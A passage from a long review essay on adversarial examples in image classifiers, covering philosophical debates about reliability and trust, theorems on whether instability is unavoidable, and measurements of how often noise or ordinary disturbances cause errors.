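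If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most cases, premise 2 needs rewording, because the differences are relevant in that they help predict the class. But the network is still wrong about the altered image. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds the faint pattern that usually accompanies ships. The pattern is good evidence of a ship only while it and visible ships occur together, and the attacker has added it to an image without a ship.

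The same thing happens with patterns that everyone can see. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a review of the philosophical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow predicted "wolf" well in the available photographs, but the network could mistake a husky standing in snow for a wolf. A developer who notices the snow can collect pictures of huskies in winter, but nobody can do the same for a pattern that people cannot see.

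The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether such patterns belong to the things photographed or are artefacts, by-products of the way networks process images. Scientists face this question with every new instrument. In a CT scan, a metal filling can produce bright streaks that correspond to nothing in the patient's mouth. A radiologist who knows how the streaks arise can infer that there is metal nearby, but one who doesn't might report a disease. Buckner argues that deep learning needs a theory of its artefacts to tell users which patterns they can rely on and when. Until such a theory exists, users can't tell from a pattern's predictive success whether a decision based on it will remain reliable under new conditions.

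A further objection is that whether instability matters depends on where the network is used. Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, argues that a process has to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones. An adversarial example has almost the same pixels as the original image, but random noise almost never produces one, so its occurrence may still be a remote possibility. An adversarial example could easily have turned a correct decision into an error at a border where travellers submit their own photographs, but not in a hospital where nobody can interfere with the scans. The same network may therefore meet the safety condition in the hospital and fail it at the border. Premise 2 obscures this difference by treating instability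 as a property of the decision alone.

### Whether a good record is enough

People often rely on things they don't understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not anyone can explain the process. On this view, a network whose answers are usually right does not need to track anything that people recognise as the reason for an answer.

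Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version called computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applied it to medicine, arguing that reliable algorithms can give doctors reason to trust their results even when the algorithms aren't transparent. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people who adopt machine learning mostly reason this way already, without saying so explicitly.

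The theory asks for more than a high score. Grote and colleagues list four kinds of support:

- checks of the program by formal methods and standard tests
- tests under varied conditions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also point out that no accepted theory explains why deep networks work on new data, so formal guarantees are hard to get. They add that the last two kinds of support assume a field with settled standards for using such tools, but in courts, for example, people still disagree about how much weight a judge should give a computed risk score.

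Computational reliabilism rejects the demand for tracking, but it is compatible with premise 3, which allows a limit on failures instead. Instability still matters under computational reliabilism, because the support it requires includes tests under varied conditions. Which conditions to vary depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of something under specified changes. On their account, the context determines which changes a user can reasonably expect, and how serious errors would be determines how much loss of accuracy the user can tolerate. A hospital could accept a network that fails on computed perturbations if it had good grounds for thinking that its scans would never contain them, but those grounds would not cover scans sent in by people who gain from a wrong answer.

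### Strange errors

Even a well-supported error rate may leave out something important. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a network that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only their records mattered, the network's answer would be better justified.

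Rathkopf and Heinrichs resist this conclusion with a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is almost always right about which photographs show cubes, but now and then he calls a cube a hippopotamus. One answer like that hardly changes his score, but it would make most people doubt whether his other answers were justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that people can usually ignore the nature of human errors because they make similar ones themselves and know roughly what to expect. With a network, people have to examine the kind of errors it makes as well as their number.

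Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error by two conditions. It results from a change to the input that people don't notice or consider irrelevant, and it gives an answer that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. The change need not be deliberate. ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that researchers picked because networks misread them badly, contains many natural examples. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong, but strange errors become possible when a network chooses among hundreds of conditions. The network might, for instance, label a brain tumour as meningitis because of an obscure pattern in the scan.

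Such errors are hard to foresee for two reasons. First, people think a hippopotamus looks more like an elephant than like a cube, but a network may relate the classes quite differently, so its next-best answer may be one no person would consider. Second, the inputs that trigger the errors look harmless, so nobody knows when to expect one.

How much this matters depends on how much harm the errors do. In the example, the oncologist makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients and the network makes 10, so the network does less harm overall unless its average error is at least five times as harmful as the oncologist's. Strange errors could do more harm because hospitals design their checks around the mistakes people tend to make. They could also do less harm because they can be easier to spot, as when a network labels a cube a hippopotamus. But a hospital that trusts a network acts on its output without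 looking, and a patient's true diagnosis is rarely so obvious.

Some evidence suggests that network errors are less alien than this account implies. In the experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could reliably predict how a network would label images made to fool it, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this result, reporting that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly from image to image, and fell almost to chance after controls for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues add that the alterations in the earlier experiments were easy to notice. People's success with those images is therefore poor evidence that a doctor could foresee an error caused by a change that nobody notices.

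Humphreys suggests limiting how strange a network's errors can be. A network would count as reliable only if all its possible answers lay within a set distance of the truth, with the distance based on which things experts consider similar. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testing covers a finite number of inputs, so it can never show that no answer will exceed the limit. They add that the rule might exclude an accurate network with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one without them, which would be hard to defend where the more accurate network would save more lives. They would still allow such networks in some uses, suggest that patients may need to know about strange errors before consenting, and want ways of compensating victims that do not depend on finding someone to blame. Their argument supports a stricter reading of premise 3, in which a known limit has to cover the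 severity of failures as well as their number, but it does not support a ban.

### What a test set measures

Test accuracy estimates only the probability that a network is right about an input drawn at random from a particular source. Grote and colleagues explain that for this estimate to be sound, the developer must draw the test inputs at random from the same source as future inputs and must not use them to choose the network, which strictly means using the test set only once. The estimate then has no systematic error, and a large test set makes a large chance error unlikely. For language models trained on much of the internet, it is hard even to ensure that the test material is new.

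A test set of 10,000 photographs checks a network's decision on only one version of each. If each of a photograph's 150,528 values can stay the same or change by one brightness step in either direction, the photograph has 3^150,528 versions, a number with nearly 72,000 digits. Accuracy on the tested versions does not even roughly predict accuracy on the rest. A developer who used test accuracy to choose between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks of Ilyas and colleagues would have picked the one that the attack defeated every time.

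So test accuracy does not reveal instability. But premise 4 is too strong, because high test accuracy may still mean that failures in use will be rare. If the inputs in use come from the same source as the test set, a network that is wrong on 1% of a large, fair sample will be wrong on about 1% of ordinary cases, however many adversarial examples lie close to them.

A defender of premise 4 has to argue that the source often changes. Grote and colleagues describe several ways in which good test results can fail to carry over. Conditions can change, as when the coronavirus mutated and its early symptoms lost much of their predictive value. Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of infections leads a government to prolong a lockdown. A network may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on notes in the margin of one hospital's scans, that fails at another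 hospital. Finally, an attacker can change the inputs on purpose, and this is the kind of change that would make the brittle classifier fail.

Test accuracy also measures only the network's performance, while what happens to a patient depends on what the doctor does with the output. Grote and colleagues note that measuring patient outcomes would ideally require randomised clinical trials. A high-stakes use may also need a failure rate far lower than a test set of ordinary size can establish, even if conditions stay the same and nobody attacks the network.

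### Facts about networks and requirements of trust

Part of the disagreement about the conclusion is over what "trust" means. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can at most rely on AI, not trust it in the full sense, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Durán and a co-author examine whether trust requires some extra factor beyond reliability. If it does, even a perfectly stable network would lack that factor, and instability would add nothing to the case. The argument has force only if "trust" has the plainer meaning of acting on a network's output without checking it.

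On that reading, premises 1 and 4 are empirical. Experiments support premise 1 for clear images, small perturbations and ordinary networks. Premise 4 is true where attackers or changing conditions can alter the inputs, but accuracy does limit the average failure rate where inputs keep coming from the same source as the test set. Premise 3 is a claim about what trust requires, and experiments cannot settle how much harm is acceptable or whether a good record can substitute for tracking. Premise 2 is only partly empirical. Experiments can show which patterns a network uses, but whether relying on a hidden correlate is good enough depends on what the network's users need to be protected from.

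The conclusion is also broader than the premises allow. Under premise 3, a limit could come from any source, including records of actual use or a mathematical proof, but premise 4 concerns only test accuracy. The four premises support only the narrower conclusion that a high test score is not by itself a reason to let a network make high-stakes decisions unchecked.

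## Whether instability can be avoided in principle

A developer can make a network both accurate and stable only if the task allows it. Several teams have proved that, for certain kinds of data, a small change to almost any input can overturn the decision, whichever classifier makes it. Other theorems show that, for data of another kind, a perfectly accurate classifier can also be stable. These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. A hospital, for example, would need to know which assumptions fit its scans and its network.

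### Why almost every point on a sphere is a borderline case

Bastounis and colleagues introduce the inevitability theorems with an artificial task, which is to classify points on a sphere in n dimensions (all the points at distance 1 from the centre). A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate, x₁, is positive (the northern hemisphere) and to class B if x₁ is negative. The points are drawn at random and spread evenly over the sphere.

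The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others, so each square averages 1/n. Markov's inequality limits how often x₁² can be much larger than that. A quantity that is never negative reaches a value a with a probability of at most its average divided by a. Setting a = 1/√n gives

probability that x₁² ≥ 1/√n is at most (1/n) ÷ (1/√n) = 1/√n.

A colour photograph of the usual size has n = 150,528, so 1/√n is about 0.0026. At least 99.7% of the points therefore have x₁² below 0.0026 and lie within 0.051 of the plane that divides the hemispheres. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, only 5% of points lie that close. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart, so almost every point can cross into the other hemisphere by moving less than 4% of that distance. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and 99.7% of the points actually lie within about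 0.008 of the plane.

A classifier that is right about every point must change its answer at the equator. If points can be moved by up to 0.051, it is therefore unstable at 99.7% of them or more, and no training could improve on it. But the altered points are not adversarial examples, because they have crossed into the other hemisphere, where the right answer is different. Nearly every input on this sphere is a borderline case, whereas hardly any photograph of a dog would truly show a cat after an invisible change.

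### How a few errors come close to every point

The two spheres on which Gilmer and colleagues trained their network, one of radius 1 inside another of radius 1.3, have no borderline cases. A rule that measures a point's distance from the centre and switches at 1.15 is always right, and no move shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. The team proved a theorem about classifiers that fall short of this. If a classifier is wrong about a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

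Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the average beyond which a bell curve has a share μ of its area. For μ = 1% it is 2.33.

The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a round cap at one pole of the sphere. In many dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap that contains 1% of the points has to extend nearly to the equator, and most other points are close to its edge. In 500 dimensions with an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.104. To double that distance, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

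The team trained 60 networks of three designs and found distances close to this limit. The networks were therefore about as stable as any classifier with their error rates could be, and making them much more stable would have required reducing their errors. One design, which was especially suited to the task, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points and had no adversarial examples. When the same design was trained on 1 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 coefficients that described its boundary were outside the range needed for perfection.

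Instability would be unavoidable at the error rates of today's networks if photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, but they are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the result for the sphere as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### How widely images spread

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the even spread with a weaker condition. An image whose n values lie between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. For each class, let U be the highest density that its images reach anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. A class that fills half the cube evenly has U = 2. Now draw a random image from a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. The probability that the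 classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer for some perturbation with a 2-norm of at most ε is at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 2 and ε = 1, this is more than 99.9%. In an image of 150,528 values, a 2-norm of 1 means a typical change of less than one brightness step per value.

The guarantee disappears quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. A class consisting of all images whose values lie between 0 and 0.5 fills only 1/2^150,528 of the cube, so U is 2^150,528. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129, a typical change of 85 brightness steps per value, which anyone would notice. Real classes are probably even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. For the common budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, the formula gives no guarantee even if the images spread evenly.

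Shafahi and colleagues also examined whether a large number of pixels is harmful in itself. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier then grows by a factor of b. The 2-norm of the image grows by the same factor, so enlargement alone makes stability no harder to achieve. The kind of image mattered much more. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values have almost as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072, but networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes this to photographs varying more within each class and so spreading more widely. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit on stability depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody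 knows exactly how real images are distributed.

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) object to arguments of this kind because the natural photographs of a class may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network assigns to it. If those photographs lie deep inside the network's region for the class, it does not matter that most of the region is near the boundary. Their own explanation makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. They argue that in a network with m classes, an attacker can usually reach any chosen class by changing about m input values. On images of digits, changes to the same 11 pixels were enough to make the network answer with any other digit. But their analysis allows pixel values outside the range from black to white, so some of the altered inputs may not be possible images.

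### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. Many image-producing networks work this way. The generator is assumed to be smooth, so two lists a distance t apart produce images at most L × t apart. If no class contains more than half the images, then for more than 80% of images, some perturbation no larger than 2L changes the classifier's answer, whichever classifier is used. As on the sphere, this happens because most random lists of many numbers lie close to any boundary that splits them evenly.

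Whether 2L is small depends on d. If the images are scaled to have a typical 2-norm of √d and L is 1, a perturbation of size 2L is 20% of that norm when d is 100 but only 2% when d is 10,000.

The team fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for at least a quarter of the images, a perturbation of 10% of the image's norm can change any classifier's answer. Two ordinary networks failed on the same share of images at about 0.02% of the norm, and an adversarially trained network did so at 0.2%. The theorem would therefore allow a classifier about 50 times more stable than the best of these. An unavoidable limit may exist, but it can't explain these networks' failures, which occurred at much smaller perturbations.

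Results that hold for any classifier also apply to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small perturbations, then a smooth generator with a very large d cannot be a correct model of natural images. The same argument applies to every theorem that covers all classifiers. People withstand much larger perturbations than ordinary networks do, which is good evidence that natural images violate the assumptions under which tiny perturbations would fool every classifier.

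### Data that force a choice

Even where a stable classifier exists, it may have to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where this is true. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to η × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

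With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, and the average then has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

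Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself. They also suggest that networks may outscore people on some tests because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

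In this task, an attacker who shifts the weak features of a +1 input by 0.06 gives them exactly the distribution they have in a genuine −1 input. Only the strong feature still indicates the original label, and it is wrong for one input in twenty. The theorem therefore depends on the classes overlapping after the attacker makes the largest change allowed. Developers have measured lower accuracy on unaltered inputs in networks trained for stability, but the training methods could be the cause instead of overlapping classes.

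### Measured gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes come that close together. In each of four standard datasets, they measured the smallest distance, in the maximum norm, between any two training images of different classes.

| Collection | Common budget | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap |
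|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In all four datasets, half the gap is larger than the perturbation researchers usually allow.

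Yang and colleagues then proved that such gaps are sufficient for stability. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. A photograph of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier still labels it "dog". The classifier therefore labels every image correctly and is stable under any perturbation smaller than r.

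The proof is sound, but it applies to complete classes, whereas the measurements cover only samples. Adding more images can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't guarantee perfect accuracy and stability on all future images, although they expect very close pairs to be rare. A gap in the maximum norm is also easy to obtain because a difference in a single value is enough, so even two pictures of the same dog could be 0.2 apart.

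The classifier in the proof also needs access to every possible image of every class. Comparing a new input only with known examples can fail badly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that, in the two-spheres example, a point on the outer sphere generally lies closer to points on the inner sphere than to other points on the outer sphere. The same paper constructs a different classifier that remains nearly perfect on the spheres under attack, so a stable solution can exist even when a natural method fails to find one.

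Yang and colleagues believe that stable classifiers exist but current training methods don't find them. Networks trained for stability did much better on their training images than on new ones, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference for some methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning stable classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

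### Limits that come from the network

A stable classifier may exist even when a particular network design can't produce one. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem by Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and Verner Vlačić about networks with a fixed number and size of layers. For each such design, there are data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that design is unstable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. A developer who fixes the design before training for accuracy may therefore have already ruled out every network that is both accurate and stable. The three mathematicians construct the data specifically for the theorem, so it doesn't show that photographs behave this way.

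Another theorem in the same survey shows that networks with the same design and perfect accuracy on specially constructed data can be either stable or unstable, even when their weights are almost identical. Measuring accuracy therefore doesn't reveal which networks are stable, and checking stability directly is often very hard computationally.

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem relating a network's size to its smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a small constant helps keep decisions stable. The theorem applies to a network with p weights that fits N examples, each with n input values and a noisy label, more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs spread out roughly as the earlier theorems assume, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(N × n/p).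 CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so N × n is about 154 million. The lower limit for a network with 1.54 million weights is therefore ten times the limit for one with 154 million. Smoothness may require many more weights than fitting the examples alone would, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a large network will produce a smooth one.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random weights, which is what "most" refers to in the title. They prove that for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single step along the gradient has at least a 95% probability of reversing the network's decision between two classes. The step's 2-norm is of the order of the input's norm divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. For a photograph, that is comparable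 to blacking out one typical pixel value, though the attacker spreads the change over the whole picture.

Daniely and Mehalel's proof shows that the score of a random network is usually close to zero, that its gradient is not small, and that the gradient hardly changes within a short distance of the input. A short step against the gradient therefore lowers the score at a nearly constant rate and takes it past zero. This makes the linear explanation of 2014 rigorous, but only for networks as they typically are before training. The theorem also assumes a constant number of layers and a smooth activation function (the non-linear step after each layer). This excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it.

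### How many images a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of instability in trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%, whether or not the inputs look like anything to a person. To sample from the manifold for "cat", they start with an image of random noise and adjust it along the gradient until the network's probability for "cat" passes 90%.

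They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation in one is uncorrelated with variation in the others, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

For samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. A second measure estimates the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it comes out too low when the true dimension is high. For CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, the results were:

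| Images assigned to one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network (94.8% clean accuracy, 0% robust accuracy) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most stable networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary network's samples had a participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions in which they vary) above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions, and its samples for a description made of random letters had as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom".

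Volume generally grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies an enormous number of images as "cat" with high confidence that no person would call cats. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the region for "cat" fills almost the whole space, every photograph of a dog lies close to it. They derived the effect approximately for ellipsoidal regions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension increases from a few to all 3,072.

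If the proposal is right, more stable networks should have regions of lower dimension that lie farther from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, deer, dog and horse had the lowest participation ratios, and the samples for these classes looked like the animals. Most samples from the other networks looked like noise.

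If the proposal is right, instability is avoidable in principle, because training can change the dimension of a network's region for a class even though the number of pixels is fixed. Salvatore and colleagues present the proposal as a hypothesis, and their derivation proves it only for ellipsoids. The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy across 18 networks has other possible explanations. For example, the top networks in the ranking they were drawn from were trained adversarially, and adversarial training might raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension through separate mechanisms.

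The sampling method also makes the correlation less surprising. An unstable network classifies random noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. A high participation ratio may therefore be partly another measure of how easy the network is to fool. A stronger test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional regions and see whether their robust accuracy rises. Nobody had tried this with any of the 18 networks.

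## How often unstable inputs are met in practice

An unstable decision does harm only if something moves the input across the decision boundary. Even if nearly every photograph has an adversarial example close by, a sceptic can doubt that a camera will ever record one or that a criminal would bother to compute one. Fog, blur or a new scanner can disturb many inputs at once, an unlucky combination of ordinary circumstances can cause a rare error, and an attacker can cause an error on purpose. The evidence is different for each of these causes.

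### Why random noise seldom finds adversarial examples

As in the linear example, a well-aimed change to an image of n values moves the score about √n times as far as random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore cross a flat decision boundary at distance r with a perturbation of size r, but random noise has to be about

r × √n

in size before it typically reaches the boundary. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that is 388 times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly.

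They also studied perturbations that are mostly random, where the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The attacker then needs a perturbation of size about r × √(n/m), where r is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision and n is the number of input dimensions. With a random 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the smallest size. On four image networks, the average sizes they measured were within 10% of this formula. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The change was invisible, but it made the network label the picture "pineapple". Harmful perturbations can therefore have a structure unrelated to the network, which matters because real disturbances are rarely pure noise.

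Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how often noise succeeds. If the boundary is flat and the noise comes from a ball of radius s around the image, then

probability of a changed decision ≤ ½ × (1 − r²/s²)^(n/2).

Noise ten times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation has about a one in ten million chance of changing the network's decision on a CIFAR-10 image. For a photograph of the usual size, the chance is less than one in 10^300.

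The team then tested real networks. They attacked each image, and if the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's size. The results below are for test images. Those for the first three collections are medians over binary classifiers.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet50 network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
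| Clean accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% |
| Images that the attack could change | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, changed by noise of twice the size | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not tested |
| Changed by noise of 5 times the size | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not tested |
| Changed by noise of 10 times the size | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

Noise exposed far more vulnerable images than the formula for flat boundaries allows. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 attempts, each with a one in ten million chance of success, should expose at most 0.02% of the vulnerable images, but noise of ten times the size exposed 41%. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may not have found the smallest perturbations, in which case the noise was larger relative to those than it seems. Even so, noise missed most of the vulnerable images on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of them on ImageNet.

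### Why a noise test cannot rule them out

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the relation round and used errors under noise to predict how close the nearest adversarial example lies. If each value in an image receives bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, and a classifier with a flat boundary then errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the boundary lies at distance

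Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) × σ,

with the same bell-curve factor as in the theorem about the two spheres (2.33 for an error rate of 1%). For σ = 0.1 and that error rate, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical size of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times as much.

The prediction held roughly for real networks. In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest image labelled "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as a network's errors under noise suggest, so explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary.

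The same formula shows that passing a noise test proves little about how far away the decision boundary is. Suppose a tester makes 2,000 noisy copies of a photograph and the network classifies them all correctly. The tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.15%. But the error rate could be that low with the boundary only 3σ from the photograph, even though a typical noisy copy is 388σ from it. With a billion copies and no errors, the tester could still claim a distance of only about 5.8σ, and that figure assumes a flat boundary.

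Some researchers still measure stability with random noise alone. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose an upper limit on a network's average error under input noise, which holds with 95% probability. They test it on data that include heart disease and breast cancer records. The limit is useful when measurements are noisy, but it does not cover changes that a patient or insurer makes deliberately.

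### The share of nearby inputs decided correctly

A user who expects noise and no attacker may not need every nearby input to get the right answer. Probabilistic robustness is the share of nearby inputs that a network decides correctly, weighted by how likely each one is:

probabilistic robustness at x = probability that f(x + r) = y,

where r is a random perturbation from a stated distribution within the budget. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that this suits reliability better than a worst-case test when nobody is attacking, because users need the risk to be acceptably low and not exactly zero. Zhao's own definition asks only that the decision stay the same, not that it be correct.

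*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 networks and seven image datasets. The table gives three of its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each value by a random amount of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or up to 0.12. The two noise columns count only images the network classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under a strong set of attacks |
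|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise added | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network keeps nearly all its correct decisions under the weaker noise and none under attack. The noise result is an average over images that differ in stability. For about a tenth of the images the network originally got right, more than 1% of the noisy copies changed its decision.

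Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. But whether it helps a user depends on how strong the noise is. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness gives roughly the share of all noisy images that a network classifies correctly. Under the weaker noise, this is 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, so the ordinary network is the better choice if there is no attacker. Under the stronger noise, the adversarially trained network does better, with 80% compared to 45%.

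Both figures apply only to the noise the testers chose. Independent random changes to each pixel are easy to generate, but rain, a dirty lens or a new scanner changes neighbouring pixels together. A hospital would have to rerun the test with disturbances measured on its own machines before it could use such a figure in a claim about reliability.

### Weather, compression and unlucky coincidences

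Ordinary disturbances that look minor can make a network much less accurate. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that they had trained on noisy pictures. It was right on 57% of pictures with strong noise, but on only 10% when the same pictures had been saved as JPEG files, a common compressed format. In one case, the network was 99% confident that a picture showed a space shuttle, then labelled the compressed version "submarine". People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and the compression was not designed to fool a network.

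Training a network to handle one disturbance can make it less accurate under another. Training on noisy images raised the same network's accuracy under noise from 40% to 68%, but lowered it from 60% to 54% in artificial fog and from 45% to 39% at reduced contrast. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 55% of images with severely reduced contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues published these results in 2019, and newer networks may be more accurate under these disturbances. A hospital still has reason to retest its network after changing how it compresses scans, because a change that no radiologist notices can affect every image.

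Rare accidents are harder to measure because a test may contain none. How often noise alone would cause one depends very strongly on the input's distance from the decision boundary. An example is a camera system that makes ten decisions a second, with fresh noise in every picture and a flat boundary.

| Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise | One error in | Average time between errors |
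|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 decisions | 74 seconds |
| 5 | 3.5 million decisions | 4 days |
| 7 | 780 billion decisions | 2,500 years |

Even in the last case, a fleet of a million such cameras would make about one error a day. Noise will seldom turn a given image into an adversarial example, but that may still be too often for a system that makes billions of decisions.

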